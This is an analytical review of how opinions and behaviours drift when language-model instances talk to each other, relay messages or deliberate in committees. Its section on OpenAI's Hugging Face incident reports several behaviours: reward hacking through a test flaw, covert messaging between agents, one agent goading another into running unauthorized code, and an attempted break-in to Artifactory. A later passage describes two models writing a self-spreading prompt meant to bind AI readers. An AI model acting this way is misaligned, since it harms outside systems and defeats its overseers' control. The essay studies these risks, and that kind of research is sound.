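Suppose a reader with β = 0.5 repeatedly consults a fixed document that supports a plan to a degree of 0.6. Since g is 0.5, the reader's support levels off at 0.69. If the document is replaced by a copy of the reader, and both start at 0.6, the source becomes more extreme whenever the reader does. Each step now raises the odds to the power 1 + β, so g is 1.5, and the copies' support goes from 0.6 to 0.65, 0.71, 0.80, 0.89, 0.96 and 0.99. A bias that is harmless with a fixed source therefore drives the copies towards certainty, and in this idealised case any β above 0 would have the same effect. This gives a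 precise meaning to Alexander's condition that the conversation lack grounding.

### Which mechanisms apply to copies of a model

The persuasive arguments mechanism depends on group members knowing different arguments. Two instances with the same weights and prompt could each have produced anything the other says. They can still accumulate one-sided arguments, because each reply includes only a few of the available arguments and each new one stays in the context, but eventually they run out of new ones. Agents that have read different files or worked on different parts of a job are more like a human group, because they have different information to share.

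Social comparison fits copies less well. It requires participants to have some desire to stand out in the right direction and to feel some surprise at the others' positions. Copies in the same situation will mostly hold the same position. A model trained on human writing might imitate people trying to outdo one another, but that would need separate evidence.

Repetition, mirroring and biased assimilation don't require any difference between the participants, so they are the mechanisms to look for between copies. An instance only has to restate its partner's point a little more strongly, or give extra weight to claims it already favours. Copies also share many of their errors, so an instance may be misled if it treats ten messages from copies as the views of ten people.

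Experiments with language models give the view limited support. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compared networks of Llama 3.2 agents with a variant of DeGroot's model in which people also hold on to part of their original opinion. The agents settled faster and moved further toward the extremes, so averaging alone doesn't describe their behaviour. But the study exposed neutral agents to biased ones, so the push toward the extremes may not have come from the exchange. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added one-sentence rules of behaviour to agents' profiles and compared the results with otherwise identical simulations. In their simulation of group polarization, rules could make agents discuss more without making group opinions more extreme.

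### The reply that most feedback levels off

Critics can accept that feedback exists and still doubt that it causes runaway escalation. The human evidence comes from single discussions, and the shifts can't continue at the same rate. On the scale from 0 to 8, where 4 is neutral, a group that moves from 6 to 7 increases its leaning from 2 to 3. Another increase of the same proportion would take the leaning to 4.5, but the largest possible leaning is 4.

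A better test is to start chains at different points and see whether the gaps between them grow. Under the feedback rule, each turn multiplies the gap between two chains by g, so the gap widens if g is above 1 and shrinks if g is below 1. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which two agents running DolphinMixtral discussed a topic from every possible combination of starting opinions, 25 times each. The pairs tended to converge on an end point that depended on the topic, as one would expect if g were below 1 over most of the range.

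The study also measured the model's prior by asking for its opinion without giving it a starting position. The agents often ended up close to this prior. On some topics, however, they ended up much more positive than the prior, and they stayed positive when the researchers negated the statement under discussion. Agreeing with both a claim and its opposite shows a bias toward agreement itself. In these cases, conversation amplified that bias rather than a view about the topic, and the effect levelled off.

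Alexander's evidence that Claude's spiritual leaning is tiny has a related weakness. A question about flatworm genetics largely determines the topic of the answer, so even a strong leaning would hardly show. Single replies to a nearly empty prompt would be a fairer comparison.

Speaking with Bowman and Fish, the editor Clara Collier raised another difficulty, which is that copies of Claude often finish in calm and near silence, whereas a self-amplifying process should make them more and more manic. *The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum* makes the same objection. A defender could answer that simplicity or agreement is growing, and is greatest when neither instance has anything to add. That answer is plausible, but like the claim that any end state is the prior, it is testable only if the defender names the quantity beforehand and shows that it rises from turn to turn.

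Even feedback that levels off can cause harm if an agent acts once its leaning passes some threshold. With b = 0.02 and g = 0.8, an agent that breaks a rule when its leaning reaches 0.05 would not do so in a single reply, but it would on the fourth turn. A safety test limited to single replies would miss this.

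## The view that goals, pressure and instructions decide the direction

The argument for the prior, that the model's leanings act on a chain at every step, also applies to an instruction that stays in every prompt, such as the task in a relay. If an operator tells each instance to make a safety notice more cautious, fifty hops will produce a very cautious notice, and the opposite instruction will produce a reckless one from the same weights. On this view, exchange has no direction of its own and only repeats the push from the task, its incentives and the prompt.

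Incentives can push an agent in a direction without an explicit instruction. Suppose an agent gets credit only for success and has a task it can't complete honestly. After each failure it has a reason to try something else, and the remaining options will increasingly be ones it avoided at first.

### One model, two prompts

The simplest test keeps the model and the starting text the same and changes only the prompt. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), Tacheny ran two relays of 50 hops on an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One prompt was to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

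Tacheny turned every sentence into an embedding and scored the similarity between sentences on a scale adjusted to match people's ratings. With the rewriting prompt, each sentence's similarity to the one before was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. With the negating prompt, similarity between successive sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

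Tacheny also searched for clusters, which are stretches of a chain where each sentence is at least 0.8 similar to the one before it and none is too far from the stretch's average. The search allows two misses in a row. With a medium limit on distance from the average, the rewriting chain had two clusters, one up to hop 18 and one from hop 21 to the end. A looser limit merged them. The negating chain had no clusters at any setting. Tacheny calls the rewriting chain's pattern contractive and the negating chain's exploratory.

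Part of this contrast follows from the instructions, since one prompt forbids a change of meaning and the other requires one. The cluster search also can't detect a chain that alternates between two opposite claims, because each sentence would differ from the one before it, so the negating chain may be less exploratory than it looks. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), on programs that language models rewrite repeatedly, cites earlier work that found similar alternation in code, which switched between a few variants under some prompts.

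Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls the pattern, but tested only one model and so couldn't compare the two influences. Ko and Geiping varied both the prompt and the model. When they replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with a neutral one, conversations between copies of the same model still fell into regions characteristic of that model. So a prompt can override a model's leanings when it dictates what to do to a text, but may leave them largely intact when it only assigns a side.

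### Chaotic committees

The outcome of a discussion can also depend on details of the prompt that are not goals. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose among three options. The paper had an earlier title that described the dynamics as "chaotic". In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, but paths from two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially until they are about as far apart as the system allows. The weather is the usual example.

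In every round, each agent writes an argument and states how strongly it favours each option. Shimao and colleagues average these preferences across the committee. They measure D(t), the average distance at round t between runs that started alike or nearly alike, and fit a straight line to log D(t) from round 3 to round 20. The line's slope, λ, is positive when the runs move apart. In the feedback model, λ would be the logarithm of g.

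In the cleanest test, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B ran on fixed hardware and always chose the most likely next word, so identical inputs gave identical transcripts. The committee received 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine changes of formatting, all with the same facts and options. Preferences diverged in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the committees often recommended different options. When the agents each gave one judgement without discussion, the recommendation often depended less on the wording. Discussion seems to magnify a sensitivity to wording that single replies already have.

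A second set of runs used commercial models, whose answers can vary even at temperature 0. In a health policy scenario, λ was 0.022 for copies of GPT-4.1-mini and 0.054 when the copies had different roles. These figures are weak evidence of amplification, because if fresh random differences merely accumulate, the distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and a line fitted to its logarithm over the same rounds has a slope of about 0.05. Shimao and colleagues accept that these runs are less informative about amplification than the deterministic ones, and they don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

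In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied how a single word can redirect a committee. They disturbed the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B while it was writing. The text changed within ten tokens (words or parts of words) in 604 of the 5,120 trials where the two most likely next words were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 where the most likely word had a large lead. They let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end, and the wording stayed different in all of them, but only three reached a different decision. The study didn't include a single agent for comparison, so it can't show that passing messages between agents adds to the effect.

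Chaos in this sense refers to how far apart runs end up, regardless of their direction. A committee that picks a public insurance option after one wording and regulated private insurance after another hasn't become more extreme. This fits the claim that exchange does not itself push instances in a particular direction. It is harder to reconcile with the view that goals and pressure explain the outcome, because the rewordings add neither.

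Runs may also be limited in how far they can spread. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each agent with an underlying belief that influences its stated opinions throughout, and finds that discussions settle within the range of those beliefs. This is closer to the view that chains return to the prior. Both findings could hold if small details decide where in the range a discussion ends.

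### How much of the past a chain keeps

The developer also sets how much memory agents have. When Shimao and colleagues let agents see only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, λ fell in all four scenarios they tried.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text along the way. The main measure was the share of runs that left their original region of meaning after the insertion and were still outside it at the end. With 400 tokens inserted (roughly 300 words), the share was 36% when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters and about 50% when it kept everything. With the full history and 1,500 tokens inserted, it was between 75% and 80%. Whether an insertion has a lasting effect can therefore depend on how much of the history the software keeps.

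Kaplanski also found that two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different regions about 35% of the time. A test that checks only whether a chain ended in a different region will therefore count some of this randomness as influence.

### OpenAI's four patterns

The most detailed evidence about pressure comes from OpenAI's explanation of why, in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misconduct.

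*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test set-up to copy the original into its answer. The answer earned a reward, so training reinforced the exploit. During one of the training runs used to make the model that drove the incident, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common.

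The second pattern is *persistence on seemingly impossible tasks*. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to participate on the board.

Unauthorized communication between agents probably grew out of training for teamwork. OpenAI trains models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it believes the habit carried over to agents that should have worked alone. Often one agent left itself a reminder in a shared system, and another agent found the note and inferred that it could send messages through the system. The overall rate stayed fairly constant over the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose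 sharply.

Finally, agents *adopted goals from one another*. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Only this last pattern is drift through exchange. Reward hacking and persistence can push every instance in the same direction even if they exchange no messages, because the instances share their training and many of them face the same predicament. Unauthorized communication lets instances exchange messages but doesn't determine what the messages contain.

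One episode shows that pressure alone can lead an agent to escalate. An agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few tools available to it. The attempt, on 8 May, failed. It came four days before the first message-board entry in OpenAI's timeline.

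Wijk and colleagues describe a similar order of events in July. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered the board. Talking to each other there then appears to have had a large effect. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They already had a reason to cheat because of their tasks, and on the board they found a particular target and the means to reach it. But the analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it can't show how many would have attacked an outside company on their own.

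OpenAI's follow-up test is closer to an experiment. The company measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and *harness*, the software and tools that surround a model when it works as an agent. The weights didn't change, but the prompt and the harness changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

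### Where the three views disagree

If goals and pressure decide the direction, the same model should grow bland when it has nothing to do and escalate when given an impossible goal. The other two views, in their simple forms, don't predict this reversal. The views also differ on what should happen when someone removes the messages but leaves the goal in place.

| Set-up, always with the same model | Chains settle on a fixed prior | Exchange amplifies small leanings | Task and pressure decide |
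|---|---|---|---|
| No task, messages allowed | The model's usual state, bland or strange | Drift toward an extreme form of the model's leanings | Blandness |
| Impossible goal, messages allowed | The same dispositions, applied to a new subject | Drift in the same direction as when idle | Escalation |
| Impossible goal, no messages | The same dispositions again | Little or no drift | Escalation in each instance separately |
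| Solvable goal, messages allowed | The same dispositions again | Drift in the same direction as when idle | Little escalation |

The closest match is between two models in the GPT-5.6 series. When Kong and colleagues left copies of GPT-5.6 Terra without a task, the copies soon introduced few new ideas. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the July attack. But these are different models, and Sol ran with some of its usual safeguards off. A proper test would run one model under the conditions in all four rows.

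Supporters of the first view can reply that a prior depends on the prompt, so an impossible goal gives the model a different prior. The proof would still apply, because it holds for any prior that stays the same along the chain. But supporters who reply this way accept that the prompt determines where the chain ends up.

### Which conditions?

The view that the direction depends on conditions predicts little unless its supporters name those conditions in advance. Otherwise they can explain any outcome afterwards by pointing to some feature of the prompt.

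Researchers have found that the operation performed at each hop, the agents' roles and the length of their memory affect whether chains converge, spread out or stay where a push has moved them. These findings provide little evidence about harm. The conditions linked to escalation are whether the task is solvable, how long the agent may work, and which system prompt and harness it uses. OpenAI identified these after the incident, so they still need to be tested on new cases.

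Conditions can also interact. In the health policy scenario, roles raised λ in committees of copies but lowered it from 0.095 to 0.052 in committees of different models. The separate effects of conditions are therefore not enough to predict their combined effect.

In response to the incident, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which suggests a better test. If impossible goals are the main cause of escalation, agents with this training should break fewer rules even when they can still read one another's messages. If they escalate just as often, the exchange of messages probably matters more than this view implies.

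## What two instances do when left to talk freely

A free conversation has no task, so any direction it takes must come from the model, the exchange or the experimenters' setup. Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and the conversations were very similar. In 90–100% of them, the instances quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They were warm and enthusiastic throughout, thanked each other increasingly profusely, and began to write in a poetic or spiritual style. By turn 30, most pairs had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. They drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned a god or anything else supernatural. In one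 typical transcript, the two instances say goodbye with "Namaste" and then keep sending each other bracketed notes about silence and stillness.

Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way, and it knew of no comparable state. It had seen the same behavior in other Claude models, and sometimes in tests where Claude had been given a task.

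The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, an average of 96 times each, or about three times a turn. "Eternal" appeared in all but one transcript, and "love" in 95% of them. Emoji use was less uniform. The most widespread emoji, a shooting star, appeared in 65.5% of transcripts, folded hands in 42.5%, and the Hindu om symbol in 32%. The spiral emoji's average of 15 uses per conversation is misleading, because a single conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

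These counts don't show when in a conversation a word appeared, and the timing matters for choosing between the three views. In both of the open conversations that Anthropic printed, consciousness comes up in the first message, which asks directly about the models' experiences as AIs in one and lists them among several possible topics in the other. This early appearance fits the view that chains settle on what the model already favours. The gratitude and mysticism, however, built up over many turns, which fits the amplification view.

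When the instances could stop whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had usually not reached the spiritual stage, the emoji or the silence. Bliss therefore occurs mostly in the turns after a natural goodbye, when the program keeps prompting instances that have already finished. Letting them stop usually prevented it, which is what one would expect if conditions decide the direction. It is harder to explain on that view why the extra turns fill up with cosmic unity rather than, for example, jokes.

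Bliss is a very distinctive end state, and it is harmless as long as the instances can only write to each other.

### What the researchers could not explain

In their interview, Bowman and Fish said they had seen similar transcripts online and had assumed that unusual prompts had caused them. Many of those transcripts came from Infinite Backrooms, a collection of unsupervised dialogues between instances of Claude 3 Opus. Bowman recalled that they were usually prophecies about the end of the world, formatted like text on an old computer terminal, and not especially blissful. He tried to get the same behaviour from newer models with prompts in a similar style, but he almost never succeeded and kept getting bliss instead.

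Fish, by contrast, used prompts meant to lead the models as little as possible. He had also built tools to sort the conversations by topic and mood, but found that they all followed nearly the same course. Both men changed their views considerably as a result, because a state that appears with hardly any prompting is better evidence about the model than one coaxed out of it.

Giving the instances a topic often only delayed the bliss state. According to Bowman, they would discuss the topic until they reached a natural stopping point, express gratitude, and then continue into bliss. A prompt had to steer them toward something else to prevent this.

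Neither researcher could say what caused the state, and they had no experiment that isolated the slight bias that Scott Alexander used to explain it on Astral Codex Ten. Comparing older and newer models didn't help much, because Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 differ in their pretraining data, in how Anthropic fine-tuned them and in how much weight each part of the fine-tuning had. Any of these could explain a difference between the models. Fish said the team had hoped someone outside the company would have found the cause by the time of the interview.

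He was also struck by how the conversations changed. They began as ordinary discussions of consciousness, became speculative, then manic, and finally quiet, sometimes with many empty turns followed by a single candle emoji. A feedback model with one growing quantity can't produce this sequence. It would need at least two quantities, with one becoming dominant as the other runs out.

Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4 and asked for its interpretation. Claude expressed surprise and wonder, described the conversations as joyous if they involved any experience, and concluded that they should continue. This suggests that a fresh instance approves of where the conversations went, but it is poor evidence of why they went there, since an agreeable model might approve of many things.

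### Where later Claude models end up

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger comparison of nine Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The prompts were different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic recorded the main topic of each conversation, how it ended, and how long it lasted before it broke down into repetition or noise. Some results appear only in charts, and a separate summary, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, gives approximate values for these.

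| Model | Most common main topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emoji (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

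In *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, consciousness was the main topic in only about 35% of Claude Opus 4's conversations, whereas the 2025 figure was 90–100%. The gap is probably due to how conversations were counted. In 2025 a conversation counted if the instances explored consciousness or their own existence at all, while the later comparison assigned each conversation one dominant topic. A pair that opened with consciousness and then spent most of its turns on a story or on thanking each other would count in 2025 but might fall under another heading in 2026. The prompts also differed slightly, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in behavior.

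The other changes are too large to attribute to counting. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Bliss went from 32% of endings for Opus 4.1 to none from the 4.5 generation onward, though zero cases in 200 conversations is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Since the prompts were much the same for every model, these differences must come mainly from training. They are some of the best evidence that where a free conversation ends depends on the model's weights.

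The emoji endings are bland, but a reader could often guess the model from the symbols. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.6 run out of things to say and trade waves or thumbs-ups until the program stops. Older models favoured stars and infinity signs, and Mythos Preview favoured plants, waves and moons. Opus 4.1 used 1,306 emoji per conversation on average, and Opus 4.5 used 0.2. Anthropic was unsure whether to call these differences personalities or merely stylistic habits picked up in training.

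Mythos Preview's typical ending is odder, because the text stays coherent. In one conversation, two instances each questioned whether the other's professed uncertainty was sincere, then wrote a sonnet together and tried to finish. One promised to let any further symbol be the last word, the other thanked it and announced that this would be the last word, and the next message was a turtle symbol. Their politeness may have come from training, but they were stuck in this loop because the program gave them no way to leave. Like the seven-turn result for Opus 4, this is evidence that the test conditions shape the end state. The behaviour is recognisable, but bland in the sense that the instances say nothing new.

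Anthropic noticed that conversations lacked direction in all the models. Some pairs invented a small task or question to work on, but the structure faded within a few turns. The view based on task and pressure predicts bland conversations between instances with nothing to do, so the newer Claude models fit this view better than Opus 4 does.

### The part the partner plays

Two further tests suggest that a model can travel a long way without a partner to build on its enthusiasm.

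Anthropic found that when a user sends Claude Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over, the model remarks on the pattern for about seven turns and seems puzzled by it. It then settles on a format, such as a serial story, a newsletter or a run of fun facts, and makes it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. In one transcript, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrink to an emoji or a "hi". The user adds nothing the model could mirror, so the growth must come from the model building on its own earlier messages. This long build-up and collapse resembles what happens between two instances of Opus 4, although the content is completely different.

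The second test, reported in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026), compared conversations between two instances with monologues by a single instance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behaviour in conversations and 98% in monologues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and some models from other companies showed a similar increase. "Spiritual behaviour" is a broader category than the bliss ending, which may be why Korpman found a little of it in Opus 4.5's conversations when Anthropic found no bliss in that generation.

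In Opus 4.5, a partner seems to have suppressed the effect. This counts against mutual mirroring as the main cause, because removing the partner should weaken an effect that depends on mirroring. It doesn't count against amplification in general, since an instance writing a monologue still reads everything it has already written, which allows feedback. A monologue may also invite reflection in a way that a chat between two assistants doesn't.

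The result also suggests that Claude's spirituality disappeared from one test with the 4.5 generation, not altogether. Korpman dates the decline in monologues to later models, with scores of 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Korpman also found that other kinds of monologue could still bring out the behaviour, including one that offered the model a menu of topics. A low rate in free conversation is therefore weak evidence that a disposition, including a dangerous one, has gone from the weights.

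According to Korpman, Anthropic kept repeating its original experiment up to Claude Fable 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Mowshowitz found few surprises in the model welfare section of the newest system card. Anthropic had first described bliss under the subject of model welfare, so this is at most a hint that no equally dramatic state has replaced it.

### Models from other developers

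In February 2026 a researcher ran similar conversations with models from several companies. Every instance had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and each model had five 30-turn conversations, each with a different open-ended opening. For most models, the conversations ended in roughly the same way whatever the opening.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 designed things together. In one conversation they drew up a plan for professional growth and improved it through numbered versions. Each then asked the other for the job details it needed to tailor the plan. One replied that it had no job and asked again, so the other picked engineering, and they resumed planning. This behavior is distinctive but mundane, and it looks like the ordinary habits of an assistant without a user. It fits the view that a chain settles on the prior. Copies of xAI's Grok, by contrast, tended to drift into what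 the researcher called word salad.

OLMo is a family of open models whose developer also releases versions saved partway through training, so researchers can see when an end state appears. The researcher ran five conversations on each of several versions. During supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the copies mostly traded offers of help. At one point in this stage, all five conversations ended up repeating two messages in an exact cycle. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy stories whose plots advanced. Early in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, they covered physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300 of that stage, four of the five had shrunk to short meditative lines about listening and waiting,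 decorated with leaves.

Five conversations are too few to give exact rates, but the changes between stages are clear. They undermine the proposal that an unusual situation makes a chat model fall back on the repetitive habits it had before chat training, because the tightest loops consisted of stock assistant phrases that the model learned during that training. Meditative endings can evidently arise in models made outside Anthropic, though the finished OLMo models had no single end state. Their conversations covered varied subjects, and some got stuck in long farewells. A model's prior may simply be spread out, in which case it has no attractor.

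Some of these runs are less trustworthy than others. A commenter, wyatt_walls, noted that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know immediately that they were both AIs, which would be surprising if their only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The researcher may have used another prompt by mistake. In one of those conversations an instance claimed to be the facilitator, but its message began with a line marking the conversation as finished, so wyatt_walls doubted that this was an attractor.

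Another experiment looked for favoured states in DeepSeek-V3 without having it talk to itself. The experimenter took the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chats between people and language models, gave each one to DeepSeek-V3, and asked the model to express whichever part of itself felt most alive. The experimenter then turned the replies into embeddings and counted the clusters by four different methods, all of which gave five. One cluster was sensual. About a fifth of the original chats bordered on pornography, but when the experimenter repeated the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no such cluster appeared, perhaps because that model has stricter limits on explicit content.

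The experimenter described these clusters as possible attractors, but the model gave only one reply to each chat, so the experiment could not show it moving toward a state or staying in one. The original chat also influenced the reply a lot. From that chat alone, a simple statistical model predicted the reply's cluster with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The wording of the question matters too, since a model asked for raw feeling will produce text about feeling. The clusters are better evidence that context changes how a model expresses itself than evidence of where repeated exchange leads.

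### Attempts to move the end state

In the February 2026 experiments, the researcher also tried several times to steer models away from their usual endings. Two copies of GPT-5.2, asked to talk about climbing, began with styles and skill levels. They moved on to why different gyms grade the same climb differently, then composed a tactful remark about this, and finished by sending each other the remark word for word. They stayed loosely on topic, but the conversation had again turned into refining a product and then repeating it.

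Banning GPT-5.2's habits worked little better. The researcher wrote a system prompt with nine prohibitions, including bans on designing frameworks, numbering versions, writing code and discussing how AIs think. The copies began by talking naturally about why a full calendar can leave people dissatisfied. But by turn 22 they had built a scheme in which a person picks two words from a menu and receives a ten-minute assignment, and they ended with a set of rules for writing a rough first paragraph.

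When given both the ban and the climbing topic, the copies stayed on climbing in all three runs. They discussed it in GPT-5.2's usual manner, tracing a fall back through hips, feet and friction to the first thing that went wrong. Three runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that two constraints together can keep a conversation on topic for at least 30 turns when neither would do so alone. It fits a compromise between two of the views, in which the conditions determine the subject and the model's leanings shape how the copies discuss it.

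Changing the roles affected different models differently. When one copy of Grok played a human user, the conversation began with a request for help with a spreadsheet. Several turns later, both copies were writing in capitals about fantasy football, video-game bosses and beer. Each message matched the excitement of the previous one and added to it. This is the clearest case of mutual amplification among these conversations, though the subjects were harmless. Copies of Claude in the same roles became quieter. They exchanged hearts and goodbyes, and the copy playing the user described closing the laptop.

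A similar drift occurred with more participants. In a simulated forum modelled on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, Claude agents began discussing consciousness after about 20 turns. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kyle Fish, noted that bliss appeared even in interactions that began adversarially.

The conversation that went furthest toward something harmful was between two different models, Claude Sonnet and Grok. They invented a colour to stand for recognition between AIs, wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a rite. They then wrote a prompt meant to bind any AI that read it to the same covenant, and described it as a virus. Sonnet eventually wrote that they seemed to be caught in a pattern and suggested stopping, and the exchange dwindled to a few symbols. Neither model had any tools, so they couldn't send the prompt to anyone. On a message board, other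 agents could have read it and passed it on.

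## What happens to a message relayed through many instances

In a relay, unlike a free conversation, an instance has no history to reread. Psychologists have studied chains like this in people since Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work. In a *transmission chain*, or telephone game, one person reads a text and writes a version of it, the next person works only from that version, and so on. Researchers run many chains from different starting texts. A change that recurs across chains must come from something the participants share, because one careless reteller would affect only one chain.

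*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reviews research showing that when people retell stories, they simplify them, express less doubt, and are especially likely to pass on emotional material. Language models also simplify, but they tend to tone down emotion.

### Hostile messages become polite

Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 relay chains. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, all much weaker than the best current models. The starting texts, which covered a wide range of styles, were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments.

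Besides toxicity, software measured three properties at each of the 50 hops. *Positivity* is the mood of the wording, scored from −1 to 1. *Difficulty* is the estimated number of years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words. *Length* is the number of characters.

To locate the attractor for a property, Perez and colleagues compared where chains started with where they ended, and fitted a straight line:

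final value = I + s × starting value

If the slope s is 0, all chains end at the same value wherever they began. If s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, they end where they started. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − s. Its position is the value that a chain would leave unchanged, which is I / (1 − s). For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, the strength is 0.8 and the position is 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.3 after 50 hops and 0.46 after another 50. A single line describes the results poorly when chains split between two end states, as the positivity scores did for both Llama models.

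Toxicity, which fell almost to zero, had the strongest attractor of the four properties, exceeding length by somewhere between 0.24 and 0.47. Perez and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models against rude text, which people broadly agree is bad, whereas there is no agreed right length. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. In two models compared before and after fine-tuning, the process seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for difficulty. However, the models already tended toward low toxicity before fine-tuning, perhaps because developers had filtered the training data.

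The task also made a large difference. Attraction was strongest when instances continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. One starting text was a furious message to a former friend who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship, but in the language of a counsellor. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become an essay on authentic connection. After 50 continuations, it was a loving farewell to someone who had died.

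In these relays, the tone of messages softened rather than escalating. This doesn't rule out other harms, because a courteous message can still recommend something dangerous, and the instances had no goals and no means of acting. The result does show that testing only one reply can rank models wrongly. In one comparison, Mistral-7B was less toxic than the smaller Llama after the first hop, but the Llama was much less toxic after nine.

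### Repeated translation garbles the facts

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked at accuracy instead of tone. Models translated short English texts (150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film script passages) into another language and back 100 times. A judge model then split each result into small factual claims and checked them against the original.

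In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. By the hundredth, the $50,000 was going to a small car.

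In the simplest design, one model translated through one language. Llama lost little accuracy through French, but on news articles its average rate of loss was more than four times as high through Thai. Mistral-7B generally did worse. In a second design, a program chose randomly between Llama and Mistral for each translation. This did slightly worse than either model alone for French and fell between the two for Thai.

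A third design sent each text through several languages before returning it to English. After ten rounds, 5.4% of claims were correct with four languages per round, compared with 6.3% with two. This small difference may come from the number of translations rather than the variety of languages, since each round takes five translations with four languages and three with two.

Mohamed and colleagues describe some distortion as unavoidable, but their other tests show that an operator can limit it. In French chains at a temperature close to 0, accuracy dipped during the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A stricter prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or change any detail also reduced distortion. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current systems.

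### Random errors and consistent drift

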